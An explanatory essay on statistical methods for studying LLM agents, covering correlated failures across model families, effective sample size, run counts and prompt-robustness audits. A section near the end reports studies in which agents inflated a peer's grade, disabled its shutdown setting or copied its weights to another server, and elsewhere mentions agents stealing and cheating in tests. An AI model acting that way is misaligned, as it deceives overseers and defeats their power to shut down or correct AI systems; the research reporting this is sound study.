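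The formula shows how this can happen. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their correlation is 0.36, they will both accept the same 9.8 per cent of false claims. Replacing one with a model from another family that accepts 25 per cent, with a correlation of 0.26, only lowers the shared rate to 9.5 per cent. The study had a similar problem because two of its families each had only one model, which was less accurate and could appear only in pairs from different families. Without those two models, the difference was 0.9 points with one classifier and zero with the other.

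The same formula works for any behaviour that is either present or absent. Two independent families that each retaliate in 80 per cent of scenarios will both retaliate in 64 per cent of them, so a high rate of joint retaliation isn't evidence that the families are related.

### The effective number of models

The effective number of models is the number of fully independent models that would carry as much information as the correlated ones a researcher actually used. If k models have outcomes with the same variance σ², and every pair correlates at r, the variance of their average is

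σ² (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent models has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0, n equals k. If r is 1, n is 1, however many models there are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. Each judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. An error was a departure from the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the effective number was

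9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

More judges of the same kind would not help much, because n cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same error rates were right about 94 per cent of the time.

Kohli also calculated the effective number for people, which helps to show how much of the correlation comes from misleading items. Ten annotators counted as 5.8 independent annotators on this task, and as 4.8 and 4.0 on two similar ones. Solving the formula for r gives correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between models on the same three tasks. Some items mislead people too, but the models' errors overlap much more. Careless slips may explain part of that gap, because they make people's errors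 look less related.

Choosing judges from different families didn't make them independent. With the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between other pairs, by 0.047, but the panel had just two same-family pairs, so this is weak evidence about families in general. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. None of the three most correlated pairs included both an American and a Chinese model, so these data show no obvious sign of the distillation that the US agencies allege.

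At a correlation of 0.39, five families have an effective number of 1.95. At the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found between families with one classifier, they have an effective number of 2.5. These numbers apply only to the tasks on which the correlations were measured. A researcher needs the correlation for the behaviour under study, measured over many situations, because one result from each of five families is not enough to estimate it.

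### Measuring relatedness from outputs

When developers keep their training data secret, researchers can try to infer relatedness from what the models write. Yax and colleagues borrowed a method from population genetics. They treat a short piece of text as a gene and each possible continuation as an allele, a variant of that gene. Two models are similar if they tend to continue the same texts in the same way:

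S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

P₁(a|g) is the probability that model 1 continues text g with a, and the sums run over all texts and continuations. The distance between the models is −ln S. Suppose there is only one text, and model 1 continues it with "the" 80 per cent of the time and "a" 20 per cent, while model 2 continues it with "the" 60 per cent of the time and "a" 40 per cent. S is then 0.56 / 0.59 = 0.94, and the distance is 0.06.

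Yax and colleagues found that 128 texts with 32 continuations each were enough for a stable estimate of the distance between two models. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide words into tokens differently. Trees built from these distances for 111 open and 45 closed models largely reproduced the known families. For five Mistral models whose history was public, the tree had the correct branches.

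A tree-building program always returns a tree, even for models that became similar through distillation or shared web text. Two models that are close together on the tree may have a common ancestor, or one may have been trained on the other's outputs.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use file compression instead. If two responses have the same structure, a compression program needs less space to store them together. With C(x) as the compressed size of response x, and xy as the two responses joined, the distance is

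(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 650 bytes together, the distance between them is (650 − 400) / 500 = 0.5. Length and the mix of characters also affect this figure, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters in each response, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance could predict.

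They applied this to the answers of 38 models from 20 providers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked whether the distances predicted which pairs of models would give the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for differences in meaning and ability. The mean partial correlation was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122).

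The link was negative on all ten benchmarks, but a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in rank. The correlation weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 when the researchers measured meaning with stronger models. Choosing five models for their diversity helped modestly. Their majority votes gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

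Either measure could help a researcher avoid using two near-copies as separate families. Neither is accurate enough to certify that two families are independent.

### Five out of five

Even independent families provide limited evidence when there are only five. Suppose a treatment has no consistent effect, and each family's result is equally likely to move up or down. The probability that all five move the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is the two-sided p-value of a sign test. Five families are therefore too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold on this test. With six families all moving the same way, the p-value is 0.031, but one exception raises it to 0.22.

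A t-test also uses the sizes of the effects and can reach significance with five families. But it assumes that effects across families follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to check that. Running each model more times makes the estimate for that model more precise but doesn't add families.

Dependence weakens the evidence much further. Suppose each family's effect is the sum of a part common to all families and a part of its own, and that all these parts are independent draws from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. All k effects are positive only if the common part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than every family's own part. The probability that it is the smallest of these k + 1 equivalent draws is 1 / (k + 1). All k effects are negative with the same probability, so the probability of a unanimous result is 2 / (k + 1).

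| Families, all moving the same way | Probability if independent | Probability if half the variance is common |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| 39 | almost 0 | 0.05 |

In this example, the directions of any two families correlate at 0.33, slightly less than the judgements of Kohli's judges. If families' social behaviour were as closely correlated as those judgements, researchers could not find enough families to support a general claim by counting them.

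### Grouping models by family

Studies often include several versions from each developer, and counting every version as a separate case repeats Galton's problem. A hierarchical model groups them by family:

outcome = overall average + family effect + version effect + run-to-run noise

The program estimates how much outcomes vary at each level. If versions within a family are nearly identical, extra versions do little to improve the estimate of the overall average.

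Suppose theft rates vary between families with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and between versions of one family with a standard deviation of 6. Leaving out run-to-run noise, the overall average for F families with V versions each has a standard error of

√(10² / F + 6² / (F × V))

Twenty models from five families give a standard error of 4.7 points. Treating the twenty as independent would give 2.6, which is far too small. Ten models from ten families give 3.7, so they provide more information than the twenty.

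With five families, the estimate of how much families differ is very rough. If five family averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 29. Jäger also points out that grouping languages by family treats Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek, and treats the languages in a young family as no more similar than those in a family ten thousand years old. Grouping models by family likewise treats two successive GPT models as no more similar than two that are three years apart.

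A hierarchical model also can't detect an influence shared by all families. If web text makes every family 15 points more cooperative, those points go into the overall average, and the standard error doesn't change. Jäger's tree-based model goes further by making the expected similarity of two languages shrink as the path between them gets longer. Researchers could do the same for language models with distances such as those of Yax and colleagues, but they still couldn't detect an influence shared by every family. To do that, they would need a model trained on very different data, such as the historical texts used to train Talkie-13B.

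It is also useful to leave out one family, fit the statistical model to the others, and predict the missing family's results. Yax and colleagues used this method to test whether their distances could predict benchmark scores. In a study of theft, a good prediction for each omitted family would be better evidence than a significant average, although anything the families share would make both results look stronger.

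### Quiz errors and social behaviour

Correlated quiz errors may not mean correlated social behaviour. A wrong answer may come from a gap in the web text that every developer uses, while whether an agent cooperates or retaliates may depend more on training choices that differ between companies. Models do behave very differently, as the crime counts in Emergence AI's uniform towns and the cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests showed.

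However, two models can behave differently on average and still be highly correlated. One might cheat in 5 per cent of runs and the other in 50 per cent, with both cheating most when the deadline is short and nobody checks the work. A general claim about the effect of deadlines would then rest on two related cases, even though the models look very different.

Researchers have also tested tasks other than quizzes. On a task of choosing the better of two responses, Kohli's nine judges had an effective number of 1.99. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, across 1,800 combinations, and compared the ratings with human ones on a subset. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. As with Spiro's forecasts, part of this correlation arises because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both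 models' ratings. Even if the human and model ratings were all unrelated and equally variable, the errors would correlate at 0.5.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰). Some of this overlap in rejections is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low with every firm.

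In all of these studies, each model judged a fixed item and no model responded to another. Tieman and Markou leave multi-agent systems to future work, but suggest that shared biases could compound in them because one model's output becomes another's input. It is still an open question how strongly model families correlate in cooperation, retaliation or collusion.

To measure how independent model families are, a researcher could put agents from each family through 100 varied situations, such as public goods games with different returns or quarrels over a server with different levels of provocation. The agents' partners would follow the same script with every family. The researcher would first have to remove the effect of the payoffs, because any sensible agent contributes more when the return is higher, and the families would otherwise look related merely because they all understood the game.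 The researcher would then correlate cooperation rates across the situations for each pair of families and use the mean correlation to calculate the effective number of independent families.

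## How many runs, and which small changes to test

Each cooperation rate in that calculation would be an estimate from a limited number of runs, and all the runs might use the same prompt and harness. The researcher therefore has to decide how many runs to do and which details to vary between them.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation. In experiments with interacting agents, this is normally the run, because agents in a group affect each other. An insult in the first minute can make hundreds of later messages more hostile, so 1,000 messages from one run are one observation of the group. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who sends a million data packets through one simulated network and has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Counting such observations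 as independent is called pseudoreplication.

Suppose ten agents exchange 1,000 messages in each run. By chance, half of all runs turn quarrelsome and contain 300 hostile messages, while the other half stay calm and contain 100. A researcher gives the agents new names, which has no effect, and does one run with the old names and one with the new. Half the time, one run will be quarrelsome and the other calm. A standard test that treats the messages as independent will then put the difference at 11 standard errors, far beyond any usual threshold, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the names mattered. Longer runs would make this false finding look more certain. With ten runs per condition, the researcher would see quarrelsome and calm runs under both sets of names.

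*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the mistake is easy to miss because it shrinks the margin of error without changing the estimate. The formula for the effective number of models also works for n messages from one run, with ρ as the correlation between them. *GYROval* (2026) notes that survey statisticians call the formula's denominator, 1 + ρ(n − 1), the design effect. In the example, ρ is only about 0.06, but 1,000 messages from one run give only as much information as about 16 messages from 16 different runs. The researcher needs more than one run to estimate ρ and make this correction.

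*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) compares two analyses of the same data, one counting agents as the independent observations and the other counting runs. In one comparison, eight copies of a Qwen model either received private briefings and discussed a budget for 30 rounds, or did neither. The outcome was how much each agent's answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire changed. The average changes were 2.00, 2.25 and 3.19 in the three runs with discussion, and 0.94, 0.69 and 0.69 in the three without. The p-value was about 6 × 10⁻⁸ when counting agents and 0.10 when counting runs.

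The 0.10 comes from an exact permutation test, which counts the ways of dividing the six runs into two sets of three that would give a difference at least as large as the one observed. Only 2 of the 20 possible divisions do, the actual one and the same one with the conditions swapped. This test therefore can't reach 0.05 with three runs per condition, however large the effect, but it can reach 0.029 with four. A t-test on the six run averages gives about 0.04, but it assumes that the averages are normally distributed.

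Zheng and colleagues conclude that interaction destroys the independence of copies, but their evidence is mixed. In one scenario, the questionnaire answers of agents with the same briefings changed by 1.68 after discussion, by 1.45 after an equal amount of private writing, and by 0.76 after neither. Most of the increase over 0.76 therefore occurred without any contact between agents. Agents in the same run were also no more alike after talking. In the two scenarios, ρ was about −0.08 and 0.03 with discussion, and 0.13 and 0.04 with briefings alone, though these are rough estimates from five to eight runs per condition.

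Counting runs rather than agents makes sense even if ρ turns out to be small, because the researcher assigns a condition to the whole group and can't know in advance how strongly its members will affect each other. If agents work in isolation, each can count as a separate run. If the researcher treats only some agents in a group, for example by warning five out of ten, the difference between the treated and untreated agents gives one observation per run.

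### How many runs

To compare two conditions, a researcher needs roughly this many runs in each:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs of the same condition, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. The 2 is there because both averages vary. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a difference of 1,

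n = 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 1 = 35.3

so each condition needs 36 runs. Detecting a difference of 2 takes only 9, because doubling the difference divides the number of runs by four.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) derive this formula in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and use it for coding agents. They ran each agent ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, and the standard deviation of its score was typically 1.5 percentage points. Results from a single town are much less stable than a score averaged over 500 tasks. In three identical runs of the rebuilt Grok town, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33, which implies a standard deviation of 16.5 to 19. Detecting a reduction of ten crimes would take 43 to 57 runs per condition.

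For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a truce, s² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in which it happens. Distinguishing a truce rate of 50 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 94 runs per condition.

Studies often use far fewer runs than they need. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins by which nine papers on self-improving agents claimed to beat rival methods. Detecting the median margin, 3.4 percentage points, would take between 5 and 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark. Detecting a margin of 1.2 points would take up to 181 runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that when two coding agents were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44 per cent of the possible draws of runs.

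Both inputs to the formula, the difference d and the standard deviation s, can be misleading when they come from a pilot study. The largest gap in a pilot is partly luck, so *Identical Runs, Different Results* recommends setting d to the smallest difference that would change a decision. The pilot's standard deviation is only a rough estimate. After five pilot runs, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the experiment might need anywhere from a third of the planned runs to eight times as many. Because the formula treats s as known, an answer of only two or three runs is too low.

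An average can also describe an outcome that no run produced, as when half the runs end in peace and half in war. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times and treated the variation between runs as part of the result, because early events can lead otherwise identical groups to different outcomes.

### What more runs leave untouched

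Results vary for several reasons, and repeating an experiment reduces only some of them.

| Source of variation | Example | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling randomness | A model happens to choose a different word | They reduce it |
| Starting conditions | Who speaks first, or which agents are neighbours | They reduce it only if each run draws new ones |
| Prompt wording | "Partner" or "opponent" | None, if every run uses the same prompt |
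| Harness choices | How many posts an agent sees, or what happens after an unreadable reply | None, if every run uses the same harness |
| Base model | Claude or GPT | None, if every run uses the same models |

Runs can differ even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model always choose the likeliest next token, because of rounding errors and the way servers group requests. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. The model then wrote in one run that it would search for a piece of code and in the other that it would check the source, and only the second run solved the task.

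Experimenters can easily hold starting conditions fixed by accident. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* reports 468 runs but uses only three random seeds, and each seed fixes the agents' dispositions, opening opinions and speaking order. The researchers acknowledge that the runs are not independent and that the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

The arithmetic for wordings is the same as for model families, with wordings in place of families and runs in place of versions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) similarly separates variation between benchmark tasks from variation within them, and more attempts at each task reduce only the variation within tasks. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 percentage points between wordings and also 10 between runs of one wording. Thirty runs of one wording estimate the average across wordings with a standard error of 10.2 points,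 while one run of each of 30 wordings gives a standard error of 2.6.

### Small changes with large effects

Small changes to prompts can substantially alter results. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) had Llama agents update their opinions after reading one another's posts, and compared the results with a standard mathematical model of opinion change. Removing only line breaks and apostrophes from the prompts brought Llama 3 closer to that model, reducing the average distance from 2.1 to 1.2 on an 11-point scale. In one of four settings with Llama 2, a small rewording raised the share of opinions on the wrong side of the question from 11.8 to 44.0 per cent, but in another the share rose only from 15.5 to 18.4 per cent. Llama 3 was not consistently more robust than Llama 2.

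Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested small changes in two simulations, with 30 runs per condition and the run as the unit of analysis (*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*). They used GPT-5.2 for the main results and repeated the experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Their later paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), gives fuller results.

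The first simulation was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers gave every agent a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. They wrote this persona as prose, as a bullet list and as a table.

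Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when both had the prose version and 23.0 per cent of the time when both had the bullet list. The gap was 76 percentage points in the earlier paper and 75.2 in the later one, with a 95 per cent interval from 62 to 88. Switching between the same two versions changed DeepSeek's cooperation by about 1 point. The table gives the changes in cooperation from the later paper, in percentage points.

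| Model | From prose to bullet list | From prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

Ye and colleagues say the three versions have the same content, but the wording also differs slightly. The prose version includes "while staying competitive" in the instruction to seek an advantage, whereas the list has a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive". That could explain Gemini's results, because the table contains the same phrase as the list and had the same effect. It explains GPT-5.2's results less well, because the table hardly affected them.

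The harness may also have contributed, because it records a defection when a model gives two unreadable replies in a row. A format that produced more unreadable replies would therefore appear to reduce cooperation. The researchers logged every such failure, so this is easy to check.

Changing how the prompt described the game had smaller effects. Describing the two actions as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other player raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points. Presenting the history of play as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics, changed the model's cooperation by at most 6 points.

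Ye and colleagues also compared live partners with four scripted opponents and concluded that interaction can amplify or dampen the effect of a format. For GPT-5.2, the bullet list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against the scripts and by 75 points between two agents. The table changed it by 59 points against the scripts but only 1 point between agents.

Interaction can't fully explain this reversal. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with prose when it played against a script that always cooperates. That is the largest gap the game allows, so with the table it must have defected in practically every round, including the first. Yet two agents playing each other with the table cooperated about 97 per cent of the time, so they must usually have cooperated in the first round, before either had seen the other's choice. Something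 else, perhaps the wording of the prompt, probably differed between the two settings.

### The echo chamber

In the second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation spent 15 rounds on a social network. They could post, repost, reply or do nothing, and saw posts only from their direct neighbours. Ye and colleagues measured how much of the interaction was between agents with similar opinions.

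With GPT-5.2, the share of interactions between agents on the same side was 46 per cent when few network neighbours had similar views, and 54 per cent when the similarity between neighbours was medium or high. In a separate experiment, the share was 69 per cent when opponents of regulation held the best-connected positions and 76 per cent when supporters held them.

All the networks in that separate experiment were in the medium similarity band, for which the earlier comparison had found 54 per cent. Results therefore varied more between networks within one band than between the bands. The program loaded its network from a fixed file, so each condition probably used a single network. If so, the 30 runs show little about how much the results depend on that particular network.

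The two papers also differ on which settings matter for GPT-5.2. In the earlier paper, showing agents ten posts instead of five significantly strengthened the echo chamber, but making more agents active each round did not. In the later paper, the number of agents active each round mattered and the number of posts shown did not.

The two papers disagree because the estimate changed, falling from 0.030 to 0.001 for one outcome, not because the later paper used a stricter threshold. The earlier paper tested three such settings on two outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Six independent tests with no real effects have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The later paper used Holm's correction separately for each outcome, and the strictest threshold for three tests is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The earlier paper's p-values for the number of posts, 0.003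 for one outcome and 0.014 for the other, would both have passed. Even 30 runs per condition did not produce stable conclusions about these smaller effects.

### Wider audits for stronger claims

A robustness audit is a planned test of whether a result survives changes that should not matter. Ye and colleagues sort the possible changes into three levels:

- The agent level covers the base model, the persona, and how the agent remembers and reasons.
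- The interaction level covers who acts when, what each agent can see and do, and how a moderator or other outsider intervenes.
- The system level covers the network, the rules of the platform, and the size and make-up of the population.

They separate all of these from changes in presentation, such as putting a persona in bullet points, which alter only how the design is described to the model.

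Stronger claims need a wider range of checks. For an exploratory claim that something can happen, the researcher should at least check that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, one seed or one model. For a claim about the mechanism behind a result, the researcher should also check whether the result depends on the persona, memory, interaction rules, environment or measurement. A claim that supports a policy needs the widest range of checks, because people may act on it. Further checks are needed when the simulation is open-ended or the stakes are high.

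For example, one run of Emergence AI's mixed town can support the exploratory claim that a Claude agent can steal when it lives among other models. One run per town is not enough to show that the agent learned theft from its neighbours, which is a claim about a mechanism, or to justify keeping Claude agents away from other models, which is a policy claim.

Ye and colleagues also ask whether a change corresponds to anything in the situation under study. If an echo chamber forms only in networks where like-minded people are already connected, the finding is narrower but still useful, but if it forms only when personas are written in bullet points, we learn something about the software and little about people.

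That distinction works differently when the study is about the agents themselves. Companies write agents' instructions as bullet lists, so a company would want to know if this formatting made its agents stop cooperating. Such a result would still rule out the general claim that "GPT-5.2 agents cooperate".

### What an affordable audit looks like

Testing every combination of details can require too many runs. Six details with two options each make 64 combinations. At 30 runs per combination, that is 1,920 runs for one base model.

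The cost depends on the experiment. A ten-round game between two agents takes only about 20 short replies, and Zheng and colleagues paid less than ten dollars in fees for their runs on several commercial models. Simulating a town for 15 days with over 100 tools costs far more, so the objection is reasonable there. But it does not justify testing no small changes at all, since even a second wording would have revealed the gap in GPT-5.2's cooperation.

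Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers first vary the details closest to the mechanism they are claiming, try a meaningful range of options for each, and include several model families before making claims about agents in general. They also recommend listing what was not tested. For a claim about cooperation, researchers would test the persona and the description of the game before the memory format.

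These rules depend on guessing correctly which details matter, and Ye and colleagues themselves write that nobody can know this without an audit. Few people would have guessed that a bullet list would change GPT-5.2's behavior but a table would not. It is therefore useful to start with a small test of many details and then run a larger test of the few that seem to matter.

A fractional design needs fewer runs in the first step because it tests only some of the combinations, chosen so that each option for one detail appears equally often with each option for every other detail. For example, it can cover three details with two options each in four combinations instead of eight.

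| Combination | Persona | History of play | First speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prose | Table | Agent A |
| 2 | Prose | Narrative | Agent B |
| 3 | Bullet list | Table | Agent B |
| 4 | Bullet list | Narrative | Agent A |

With 15 runs of each of the four combinations, the researcher can compare 30 runs with prose against 30 with a bullet list, and reuse the same 60 runs for the other two details. Three separate experiments of the same precision would take 180 runs. Eight combinations are enough to test six details. With eight runs of each, the 64 runs would have 80 per cent power to detect any difference larger than about 0.7 standard deviations.

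A fractional design saves runs by testing only some combinations of details, so it can confuse the effect of one detail with an interaction between others. For example, if a bullet list matters only when the history is a narrative, part of that effect will look like an effect of who speaks first. The design is therefore better for finding details that may matter than for proving that a detail has no effect. The researcher should retest any large effect separately, along with the combinations of details most likely to interact.

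Another method is to write many versions of the prompt and pick one at random for each run, as in the plan with one run of each of 30 wordings. This needs no extra runs. If both conditions use the same set of wordings, the difference between conditions no longer depends on a single wording. The versions have to differ in ways that other researchers' prompts might, because 30 near-copies would show very little.

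Averaging across wordings can also hide how much the results depend on the wording. GPT-5.2 cooperates about 73 per cent of the time on average across the three persona formats, but its rate with each format is far from that average. Researchers should therefore report the spread across wordings and whether the main effect reverses under any of them.

### Model versions, plans and logs

A developer can change or withdraw a hosted model during a study, which adds variation that the researcher may never see. In Zheng and colleagues' DeepSeek data, the runs with discussion used a model called "deepseek-chat", those without it used "deepseek-v4-flash", and nobody had recorded the exact versions. The comparison between discussion and no discussion may therefore also compare two models. The researchers disclose this and do not treat the comparison as a test of a single version.

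Recording the exact model version, provider, date and settings for every run lets researchers see when the model or its settings have changed. If they also run the conditions in random order, a silent update halfway through will affect both conditions about equally. With an open-weight model, researchers can keep the model file and repeat the experiment years later.

Pre-registration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. The plan states the main outcome, the number of runs, the reasons for excluding a run, and how much a result may change in an audit before the researcher gives up the claim. This prevents a researcher from choosing the most favourable outcome afterwards or adding runs until the p-value falls below 0.05. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns against picking the best run after looking at the results. In one of its examples, an apparent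 gain of 0.3 on a task disappeared when both systems repeated the task.

Zheng and colleagues did not pre-register their study externally, and they named the personality questionnaire as their main outcome only in the paper itself. The choice of outcome mattered because discussion changed the questionnaire answers in both scenarios but changed agents' conformity in only one. The researchers did settle the design of the private-writing condition before looking at its results.

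Pre-registration is weaker protection in experiments with AI agents than in research on people, because a researcher can run a small simulation in an afternoon, see the result, and then register a prediction of it. The plan should therefore report all pilot runs and leave them out of the final data, as El Kandoussi did. The final runs should use new random seeds and starting conditions.

Other researchers can check an analysis only if they have the prompts, the harness code and the complete logs. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ye and colleagues recorded the seed, the full prompt, the raw reply and both players' actions for every decision. Zheng and colleagues released their questionnaire data for each run, so anyone can recalculate the p-values with the run as the unit of analysis. But they did not save how much text agents wrote in the runs with discussion, so they could match the private-writing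 condition to those runs only on the number of replies. If agents wrote more in discussion than in private, the extra text might explain some of the remaining difference between the two conditions.

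## A design worked through: do agents favour partners built on the same model?

Companies often have copies of one model check each other's work or negotiate for different clients. If agents treat a partner better because it runs on their own model, a copy makes a poor auditor, and two copies may go easy on each other in ways that harm a client. Published experiments have had mixed results, partly because most vary either the partner's actual model or the agent's information about it, but not both.

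### Models that think they are playing themselves

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent got 10 points a round, and the program multiplied the points they contributed by 1.6 and split the total equally. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In half the games, the prompt called the opponent "another AI agent". In the other half, it falsely gave the opponent the agent's own name, so GPT-4o read that it was playing GPT-4o. Agents also received an instruction to put collective welfare first, an instruction to maximise their own payoff, or only the rules.

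The researchers then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without asking for reasoning or reminding agents every round who the opponent was. The table shows how much the agent's own name changed its average contribution, in points, when both players had the same kind of instruction.

| Model | Collective, study 1 | Collective, study 2 | Rules only, study 1 | Rules only, study 2 | Selfish, study 1 | Selfish, study 2 |
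|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In study 1, the name lowered contributions under the collective instruction and raised them under the selfish one. Agents with the collective instruction presumably give a lot and selfish ones give little, so anything that made agents follow their instructions less closely would produce the same pattern, whether or not self-regard was involved. When agents were given only the rules, the name changed contributions by about half a point at most.

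Most of the effects shrank in study 2, and several changed sign. The reminders may partly explain the larger effects in study 1. Sonnet 4 occasionally mentioned them, and in one game it counted "the SEVENTH reminder" and read them as "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". Neither study included a prompt with another model's name, so we can't tell whether agents reacted to their own name or to any name at all.

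In a third study, Long and Teplica had four real copies of each model play together. Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction now contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing copies, although it had mostly contributed less in the first two studies. The real copies may not explain the change, because going from two players to four also cut the return on each contributed point from 0.8 to 0.4.

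### Protecting a colleague

In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues reported that models sometimes resist the shutdown of another agent. In some scenarios, an agent graded a peer's work and knew that a low grade would get the peer shut down. Some agents inflated the grade or disabled the shutdown setting, and in other scenarios some copied the peer's weights to another server. Agents did these things more often when a file or memory described the peer as a trusted collaborator.

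A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same trend in most scenarios but not always the same rates. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published figures by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different figures when it reran that model with its own unchanged software, so the hosted model may have changed.

The replication then replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, agents protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. This is evidence against the explanation that agents protected the peer out of a special loyalty to AI systems. The experiments varied the history between the two agents but not whether they shared a model, so they provide evidence about how agents treat colleagues, but not about how they treat copies of themselves.

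### Similar models and shared labels

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), Potter and a partly different team tested actual similarity. They paired 23 open models in all 276 possible ways, including each model with itself, and measured how similar the two models' internal activity was when they read the same texts. In a public goods game, the players' final wealth was about 35 per cent higher at a similarity of 1 than at 0. This association remained when they controlled for the gap between the two players' contributions or for differences in general ability. Across their cooperation games, it also remained when they controlled for whether the two models were identical or from the same family.

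However, the researchers could not assign similarity at random, and players read each other's reasoning after every round, so similar models may simply have understood each other better. Frequent contact between copies may also reflect a model's popularity with all agents rather than a preference for its own kind. In Roytburg and Ippolito's networks, gpt-oss agents commented on one another 44 per cent more than chance predicts, but agents on every other model also sought them out. Magistral agents commented on one another 15 per cent less than chance predicts.

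Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separated the effect of family labels from the effect of the models themselves. Groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to agree on a leader or on members to remove. Agents saw no family labels, the true labels or shuffled ones. The researchers scored how closely voting blocs matched the families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. In the removal game with three agents from each of three families, the score was 0.04 without labels and 0.76 with true ones. With shuffled labels, the score was 0.69 against the false families and 0.13 against the real ones.

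The groups also split when the labels were arbitrary colours. This is strong evidence that the label mattered more than the model, but not that agents cared about their own kind. A group that has to agree on whom to remove needs a way to choose, and a label is a convenient one.

Labels can also make agents discount outsiders. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven peers all supported. Models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time when the peers had no label, 16.4 per cent when the peers belonged to the model's own family and 6.9 per cent when they were GPT models. Only the fall was significant (p = 0.007), though the rise (p = 0.086) became significant when Soffer and colleagues left out one unusually conformist model. Researchers who compared only "same" with "different" would have found a gap of 9.5 points and might have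 called it favouritism, although most of it came from distrust of the other family.

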